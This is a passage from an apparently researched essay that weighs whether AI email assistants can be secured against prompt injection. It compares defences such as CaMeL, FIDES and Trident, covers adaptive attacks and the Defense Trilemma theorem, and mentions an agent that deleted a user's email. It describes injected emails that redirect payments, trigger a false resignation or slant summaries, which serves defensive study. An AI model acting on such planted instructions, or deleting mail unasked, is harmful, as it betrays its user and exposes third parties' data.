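An average completion rate depends on the mix of tasks, so it can obscure this loss. If half of an assistant's tasks resembled those in AgentDojo and half resembled those in ReplanInject, CaMeL would complete (42.3 + 7.4) / 2, or about 25% of them, and the undefended agent would complete about 84%. The true mix is unknown because nobody has published how often real users make each kind of request.

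Across 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, with and without attacks, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, and CaMeL finished the user's task 116 times. In 574 runs, its policy blocked an action because it depended on untrusted data, even though the action contained nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the reader failed to extract what the program needed.

These results are somewhat unfair to CaMeL. The same researchers designed both ReplanInject and a competing defence, and they used policies that CaMeL's developers had written for AgentDojo. A refused action also ended the run, whereas a real product could ask the user.

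In their tests of FIDES, approving every request the assistant made raised the share of attacked tasks it completed from about 3% to 75.2% with Sonnet 4.5, and from about 5% to 36.6% with GPT-4.1. But the planner then read text drawn from untrusted data in most runs, including 90% of those with Sonnet 4.5. After that, the user's review was the only protection left.

### Trident's form and budget

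The Trident design is meant to give an email limited influence over the plan. In its main example, the user's manager, Jane, has forwarded a caterer's email about a team event. The user tells the assistant to handle the requests in the email and pay from the team account. An attacker has added a line saying that the caterer's bank details have changed.

The design uses three models. Before any model reads the email, the first writes a policy for the task based on the user's request and the company's standing rules. The policy allows a single payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier on file. The second model plans the task but never sees the email's text. The third has no tools. It reads the email and answers the second model's questions by filling in a form. Ordinary software checks everything the models produce.

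The form has fields for whether the email contains an invoice and which of three suppliers on file sent it. The planner may see those two values, because each comes from a short fixed list. The amount and a draft reply stay hidden from it. The account number comes from the company's own records, so the attacker's new bank details have no effect. An inflated amount under $5,000 could still pass, since no trusted record shows what the caterer should charge.

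Trident counts how much information the planner gets from untrusted text, in bits. The invoice question gives it one bit, and the supplier question, with three possible answers, gives it about 1.58. Learning whether an action succeeded or failed can add another bit. If an administrator limits the form's answers to β bits and the success-or-failure signals to σ bits, an attacker can steer the assistant into at most 2^(β+σ) different courses of action, other things being equal. This limit has a computer-checked proof.

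The bound is correct but not very reassuring at the levels that real tasks need. The median ReplanInject task used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits in total would allow nearly 17 million courses of action, and an attack needs only one harmful course to succeed. In their main tests, the researchers set the limits too high to take effect, and they credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

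Trident completed between 54% and 74% of attacked ReplanInject tasks on four models, and asked the user for approval about once per task. No attack succeeded if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. The paper's estimate is at most 0.6% for a user who wrongly approves one in ten of those requests. The testers in Anthropic's study approved nearly nine in ten dangerous commands, and for a user like that the rate would be close to 4.8%.

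The hardest tasks were still the 18 most open-ended ones, in which the email decided which actions to take. Trident completed only 22 to 41% of the attacked runs on these tasks. On the three tasks that amounted to "do what this email says", 14 to 28% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, because the attacker's request looked like part of what the user had asked for. The paper concludes that no policy can always distinguish the two when the user makes such an open-ended request.

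Trident's guarantee also covers only which actions the assistant takes, not whether a permitted message reveals something private. As with CapLite, an attacker with access to the supplier's account could still get the price ceiling in a reply the policy allows.

Each ReplanInject task cost between $0.10 and $0.24 with Trident, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for the undefended agent. At that rate, handling 50 emails a day for one person would cost $5 to $12 a day. A company might well accept this for staff who handle payments, and the tasks that the assistant can't finish matter more here than the cost.

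### False information in an ordinary email

Dongol's invoice example showed that false information can mislead an assistant that never follows an injected instruction. Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of context-dependent tasks, and used it to test eight defences with GPT-4o-mini. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES. Some defences nearly always stopped an agent from using a tool the user hadn't authorised, but none did much against an attacker who supplied a false account number, invented a fact that changed the agent's decision, or distorted a comparison.

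In those attacks, the agent used the right tool for what looked like the right reason, so checking whether the action is permitted does not catch them. Progent, the defence that best blocked unauthorised tools, completed fewer than 30% of the ordinary tasks.

The same weakness affects a planner that sees only yes-or-no answers. If the user says to pay the deposit once the venue confirms the booking, a forged confirmation can trigger the payment by changing one answer from no to yes. Trident can take a payee's account from company records, but few facts in an ordinary inbox can be checked against such records.

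### What vendors have adopted

Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that can veto any action the browser's agent proposes. Google says that Willison's two-model design and CaMeL partly inspired it. The critic sees only a description of the proposed action, so text on the web page can't reach it directly. Google Cloud describes the critic as part of auto browse, the feature that lets the agent carry out tasks on websites.

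Chrome reverses CaMeL's arrangement, in which the protected model plans and the exposed model only reads. Chrome's exposed model makes the plan, and a protected model, the critic, checks it afterwards. The agent can therefore respond to whatever it finds on a page, which a shopping agent has to do. But the outcome depends on the critic's judgement, so Chrome has the same weakness as Claude's auto mode.

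Chrome also has limits that are closer to CaMeL's. When the model writes a web address, software allows it only if it is a known public one. For each task, a component that hasn't read any untrusted pages decides which sites are relevant, and the agent can't use the others. Google planned to keep separate lists of sites that the agent may read and sites where it may also act, but began with a single list for both.

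Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on 20 May that FIDES was available to developers as a component of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The post says that most agents in use rely on a warning in their standing instructions or a hand-written allowlist. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes that add information flow control to GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant.

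These designs are easier to apply first to a coding assistant or a company's own invoice agent than to a general mailbox. The developers know which tools the assistant has, which records they can trust and roughly what each task involves, so they can write the policies once. Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, has to answer whatever an employee asks about any message. In the ReLeak attacks, which Cato reported after the release of FIDES, a stranger's unread email still reached the model that wrote Copilot's answers and used its tools.

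## The argument that such assistants cannot currently be made safe

CaMeL and similar designs can stop a stranger's email from choosing an assistant's actions, but they fail at most tasks in which the email is supposed to have a say. Many security specialists go further and argue that developers can't currently make a general email assistant safe at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from commands in the text it reads.
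2. Attackers adapt to each defence and try again when they fail.
3. The tasks people most want from an email assistant need private data, untrusted input and outbound action together.
4. Human supervision either misses attacks or takes so much effort that the assistant is no longer worth having.

If models confuse instructions with content and attackers persist, some attacks will succeed against an assistant that combines private data, untrusted input and outbound action. A supervisor who has stopped reading the assistant's requests for approval won't prevent the theft of that data.

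Some people take this to suggest that no language model will ever be safe in this role, others that present models aren't, and others that the risk is unacceptable only for people with sensitive data or determined enemies. A better model would refute the claim about present models but not the claim about all models. Someone who worries only about high-risk users can accept that attacks sometimes work.

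Willison and OpenAI also mean different things by "safe", which explains much of their disagreement. For Willison, a defence has to hold against an attacker who is looking for gaps in it. OpenAI aims for a risk low enough to be worth accepting, as people accept the risk of online scams.

### Who holds which version

Hardly anyone claims outright that safety is impossible in principle. David C comes closest, calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make such attacks less likely and less damaging. He concludes only that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs", which implies that some systems can tolerate it.

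In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and concedes that deterministic guarantees are "challenging". But it doesn't treat this as a reason to withhold the product. It expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive, until users can trust the agent as they would a security-conscious colleague.

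The claim is best supported for current models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" with the present class of language models. It says that better models and detection may help, but that the resulting defences will probably still be heuristics that an attacker can break.

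In August 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." That October, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Schneier and Barath Raghavan said the problem might be unsolvable in today's models because nothing marks which tokens carry authority. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) blame some weaknesses on choices that developers could change, such as training models to be overconfident and eager to please. They think resistance to injection needs "fundamental advances in AI science". Separate input streams of the kind tested in *Multi-Stream LLMs* might turn out to be one such advance.

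Willison takes a similar view, saying that in application security "99% is a failing grade". He was answering an article in *The Economist* that recommended the approach of Victorian engineers, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so built with large safety margins. Willison thinks this approach is wrong for security. Flaws in iron occur more or less by chance, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses.

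In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. The advice covers browsers, which differ somewhat from email assistants. Besides prompt injection, Gartner worried that agents would make expensive mistakes in purchases and that employees would have the browser complete their security training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* quotes the analysts as saying that security chiefs must block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future". Gartner doesn't seem to have revised this advice in 2026.

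OpenAI recommends Lockdown Mode only to some users, which fits the narrowest conclusion. The joint guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries issued in May 2026 also fits it, at least as written. That guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) co-wrote, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data.

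One of its examples is close to the purchasing manager's job. A company gives an agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts so that it can approve purchases and write to suppliers. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the agent did everything under its own name.

Almost every work mailbox contains something sensitive, so an organisation that followed the agencies' guidance literally would keep agents out of nearly all of them. For office email, the narrow conclusion therefore has much the same practical effect as the broader one about current models.

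### What changed in 2026

British officials gave more practical advice during 2026 but showed no more trust in the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC expected significant benefits from agents, particularly in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk work, and told organisations to start small.

On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC added interim advice. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), organisations should not rely solely on the safeguards built into a model. They should block network connections by default where possible, give each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, make a named person responsible for it, and be able to stop it at once. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace this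 advice. Such detailed advice is useful only to organisations that intend to deploy agents, so the NCSC evidently expects agents to spread despite their weaknesses.

OpenAI was a little more optimistic by March 2026, when it wrote that it expected a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, but that using one may not always be feasible or worth the cost.

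Willison's position has softened slightly too. He had predicted that 2026 would bring a "challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents, referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986. After Anthropic published the results of its test in August, in which 720 attacks failed, he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong, though he still had doubts about the test.

### What the Defense Trilemma proves

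A theorem from 2026 might seem to settle the question in principle. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They suppose that every prompt *x* has a score *f*(*x*) for how far the model's behaviour departs from what it should be, and that similar prompts have similar scores. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The wrapper *D* turns each prompt *x* into a prompt *D*(*x*), and a developer might want it to have these properties:

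- *Continuity*: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- *Utility preservation*: *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt, so harmless requests pass through untouched.
- *Completeness*: *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt, so whatever reaches the model is safe.

According to the theorem, no wrapper can have all three if the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

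In a simple example, the prompts are the points on a line from 0 to 1, each point's score is its position, and scores below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper must leave every safe prompt unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous and its outputs for these prompts approach 0.5, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. The general proof works the same way, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean.

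This guarantees only that one prompt sits exactly on the threshold, and that prompt may do little harm. To show that some prompts stay clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that beyond the threshold the score rises faster than the wrapper can lower it. They report that this held in the two tested models that had an unsafe region.

The theorem is correct, but its assumptions exclude most of what vendors do. In the example, a wrapper that replaced every point from 0.5 upwards with 0 would be complete and would leave safe prompts unchanged. It would not be continuous, because 0.4999 would stay the same while 0.5 would become 0. Any filter that either passes or blocks a message is discontinuous in the same way.

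Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover training a model to behave safely, changing its architecture, hard blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters, combinations of defences, adaptive thresholds, human review, or systems that can reject a prompt instead of rewriting it. It therefore doesn't apply to Google's content classifiers, Claude's auto mode or a user who approves each email.

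Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, so no continuous path connects one prompt to another. For a finite set of prompts, the paper proves only the weaker result that a complete defence must turn some different prompts into the same one, and so lose information. This loss need not harm an email assistant's work if the lost information is the attacker's instruction.

The theorem therefore rules out one kind of perfect prompt-rewriter. It does not settle whether anyone can build a safe assistant. CaMeL is already evidence against the claim that such assistants cannot currently be made safe, because its rules hold whatever an attacker writes, though only for tasks it can plan in advance.

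### Attacks tuned to the defence

The case against current models rests on experiments whose results depend heavily on whether the attacker can study the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that some prompt injection defences whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero failed badly or completely against stronger attacks tailored to them.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, got similar results with a small language model that they trained to write attacks. They first tested it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded 4 to 7% of the time on average, while PISmith's succeeded 87% of the time. When PISmith had ten attempts at a task, at least one worked in almost every case. It was trained on only 100 examples of one kind of question, but its attacks carried over to twelve other sets of tests.

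The researchers also tried seven other defences on a small open model, but none both kept the model useful and withstood PISmith. The ones that resisted better did so by blocking a lot of harmless text as well.

On AgentDojo, they attacked three of OpenAI's small models:

| Model attacked | Best ready-made attack | PISmith, one attempt | PISmith, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 62% | 78% |
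| GPT-4.1-nano | 20% | 64% | 81% |
| GPT-5-nano | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| GPT-5-nano, after broader training of the attacker | 2% | 52% | 75% |

GPT-5-nano would have seemed almost invulnerable if tested only with ready-made attacks. More varied training then doubled the attacker's success rate, even though GPT-5-nano had not changed.

Yin and colleagues conclude that current models and defences are not yet good enough for secure real-world use. Their results support this for the models they attacked, but those are small, cheap and far behind the best models of late 2026. The evidence on stronger models is more mixed. *The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc's guide for developers, cites figures from Anthropic's own February 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With every safeguard on, automated attacks took control 8% of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a computer, and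 50% of the time with unlimited attempts. In coding environments, the rate was zero.

Later Claude models have done better, including in the test with 720 failed attacks. The best models now seem to distinguish instructions from content most of the time, so the premise that they confuse the two holds only because it includes the word "reliably". How much that qualification matters depends on how often attackers can try.

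Vendors can adapt as well. OpenAI trained its own automated attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and learns from those that work. The attacker can read the private reasoning of OpenAI's browser agent, which outsiders can't, and rehearse each attack in a simulator. In one attack it found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all its users.

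This reduces the attacker's advantage of moving second, because the vendor can try many of the same attacks before release. But the vendor still has to find nearly all the attacks that work, because an attacker needs only one.

### What a 1% success rate means

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

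Willison's failing grade reflects how easily an attacker can offset a lower success rate by sending more emails. Cutting the rate to 0.1% lowers the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds to about 10%, but sending 1,000 emails restores it to 63% and costs almost nothing.

If an attacker sends one email to each of 100 people, the 63% is the chance that at least one of them loses data, and each person's own risk is still 1%. The 63% matters to a criminal who will take anyone's data, but the purchasing manager, deciding whether to switch the assistant on, has more reason to care about the 1%.

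Repeated attempts on one target don't seem to have independent chances of success. If they did, sending all 100 emails to the same mailbox would raise the manager's own risk to 63%. PISmith's first attacker succeeded against GPT-5-nano 24% of the time, so ten independent attempts should have produced at least one success in 94% of cases, but the measured figure was 38%. The attacker evidently succeeded repeatedly on some tasks and failed every time on others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a success rate of 8% would give a 57% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but unlimited attempts reached only 50%.

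Retrying can also expose an attacker. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so a company that logs failed tool calls may spot the attack early. But anyone can subscribe to the same assistant, so an attacker can do most of the refining on their own account and send the victim only the finished version.

So persistence helps an attacker greatly against a large population of users, but less against a particular person. The benefit falls between the two when a competitor targets an executive, because the competitor has the resources to study the executive's suppliers, projects and habits.

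### Whether the work needs all three ingredients

The premise about core tasks is true of answering a supplier from a private file and false of summarising the morning's mail.

*Design Patterns* recommends building on that difference. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Its patterns achieve this by giving up the ability to do arbitrary tasks. A company could follow the principle by using several narrow assistants instead of one general one. One might match invoices to orders on record, another offer free slots to people who ask for a meeting, and a third draft replies for the user to send.

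This recovers a good deal of the value, because much office work is repetitive and predictable enough for a developer to decide beforehand what a stranger's message may influence. Narrowing the setting seems to help even without a guarantee. manveerc attributes the gap between 8% and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the environment, since the model was the same in both. That doesn't show that a narrower setting is safe, because a researcher later used a web page to hijack Claude Code.

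The narrow designs can't carry out a request to deal with whatever has come in, which is also the kind of task that CaMeL handles worst. For people who want an assistant for that purpose, the premise is true.

### Whether supervision has to fail

The premise about supervision is the weakest of the four, because it rests on the assumption that people must either approve the assistant's actions carelessly or do the work themselves. Suppose a manager would need six minutes to find the forecast and write to the supplier, but only one minute to read the assistant's draft. The manager can read the draft before approving it and still save five of the six minutes.

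The manager's approval can protect against leaks with little effort, even when it does little to catch errors. To catch a theft, the manager need only notice that a two-line message about quantities also mentions a price. Confirming that the quantity is correct would mean opening the spreadsheet again, which would take up most of the time the assistant saved.

The best evidence for the premise is Anthropic's study, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, but they were using a coding tool. There seems to be no comparable study of people approving emails, so nobody knows what share of bad drafts the manager would catch.

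Approval can't catch anything the draft doesn't display, such as the images that Copilot Cowork put into messages. It also doesn't help when the assistant works overnight. So the premise holds for an assistant that works unattended, but probably not for one that sends a few short replies a day while its owner watches.

### The comparison with a human assistant

OpenAI's main reply is that people get fooled too. Companies have always given human assistants access to inboxes, diaries and payments, and criminals deceive those assistants by email every day. Employers set spending limits, ask for a second signature when a supplier's bank details change, and accept the remaining losses. No employer demands proof that a new secretary can't be deceived. OpenAI recommends working out which controls should apply to a person in the same position, and building those for the AI assistant.

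The comparison with people has become more apt as attacks have changed. According to OpenAI, the most effective injections now look like social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. Spotting one has become as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to expose it. If a model resists such manipulation as well as a person does and works under the same limits, it seems odd to call only the model unsafe. In Anthropic's study, the automatic reviewer caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

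The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that companies can train their staff, whereas prompt injection is a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. It also argues that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. These objections are only partly fair, since OpenAI does train its models against attacks and most of its advice is about system design.

A better objection, from Schneier and Raghavan, is that experience of human error is a poor guide to when a language model will fail, because models have made mistakes that no competent person would make. A drive-through worker, for example, would not empty the cash drawer because a customer had slipped a demand for it into an order, but language models have made mistakes of that sort. The best models now mostly avoid the crudest of these mistakes, but controls designed for people are most likely to miss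 the stranger failures that remain.

Scale is probably the more lasting difference. Thousands of companies use the same assistant, so an attacker can practise on a copy of it before targeting a victim, which a con artist can't do with a human secretary. An attack that works on the copy may then work at all of those companies at once. An assistant can also search years of mail in seconds, so one mistake may expose more than a person would have had time to find. This doesn't refute OpenAI's reply, but it does mean that an AI assistant needs tighter limits than a person doing the same job.

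### Attacks in real email, and what they have cost

People deciding whether to use an assistant can reasonably judge it by expected loss rather than by whether it is perfectly safe. The expected loss in a year is the number of attacks, times the share that succeed, times the average cost of a success. Suppose the manager receives 50 injected emails a year, a successful one costs £20,000, and the assistant saves time worth £4,000. Willison would give a failing grade to attack success rates of both 2% and 0.1%. But at 2% the expected loss is £20,000, five times the saving, and at 0.1% it is £1,000, so the assistant pays for itself.

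This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a defence is worthless unless it is perfect, but it depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many injected emails an ordinary mailbox receives, and a few very large thefts may account for most of the average cost. Criminals will also send more of these emails if the attacks become profitable.

Injections have begun to appear in real phishing. In October 2026, the security firm Barracuda described a campaign in which each email targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant, as Mascellino reports. The email carried a password-protected attachment and gave the password in the text. Hidden instructions could make the assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary, which would help the attackers if the recipient had overlooked it. The attackers were using the assistant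 to make an old trick more effective, so removing its ability to take outbound action would not have helped.

Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article mentions no losses from it. Two months earlier, Underhill (2026) had reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents this way. The ReLeak researchers knew of no exploitation. In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars to prompt injection, and worried that people might not take it seriously until somebody did. None of the later reports describes such a loss, although theft through an assistant could easily go unnoticed.

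The absence of known losses is evidence that the risk to an ordinary user has been small so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. David C compares the situation with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few were protected against it. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare. He fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their software. The comparison may be too hopeful, because developers eventually had a complete fix for SQL injection.

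### OpenClaw and the people who accept the risk

Many people have adopted this kind of assistant even though security specialists were telling them to avoid it. The personal assistant OpenClaw had more than 114,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub when it was two months old. A star is a bookmark and doesn't prove that anyone installed the program, but Willison called the adoption incredible, especially as OpenClaw was awkward to set up.

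This is good evidence of demand, and it suggests that people will use such assistants at work even if advised not to. It is weaker evidence that users have weighed the risk. Even Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment, did not expect OpenClaw to start deleting her email. Willison, who understands the danger well, said in a 2025 talk that he gets enormous value from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible but is deeply concerned about the risks.

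These assistants also put people other than their users at risk, because a mailbox contains other people's secrets, such as a competitor's quote or a colleague's salary. A purchasing manager who connects an assistant like OpenClaw to a work account accepts the risk for all of these people, most of whom will never know about it.
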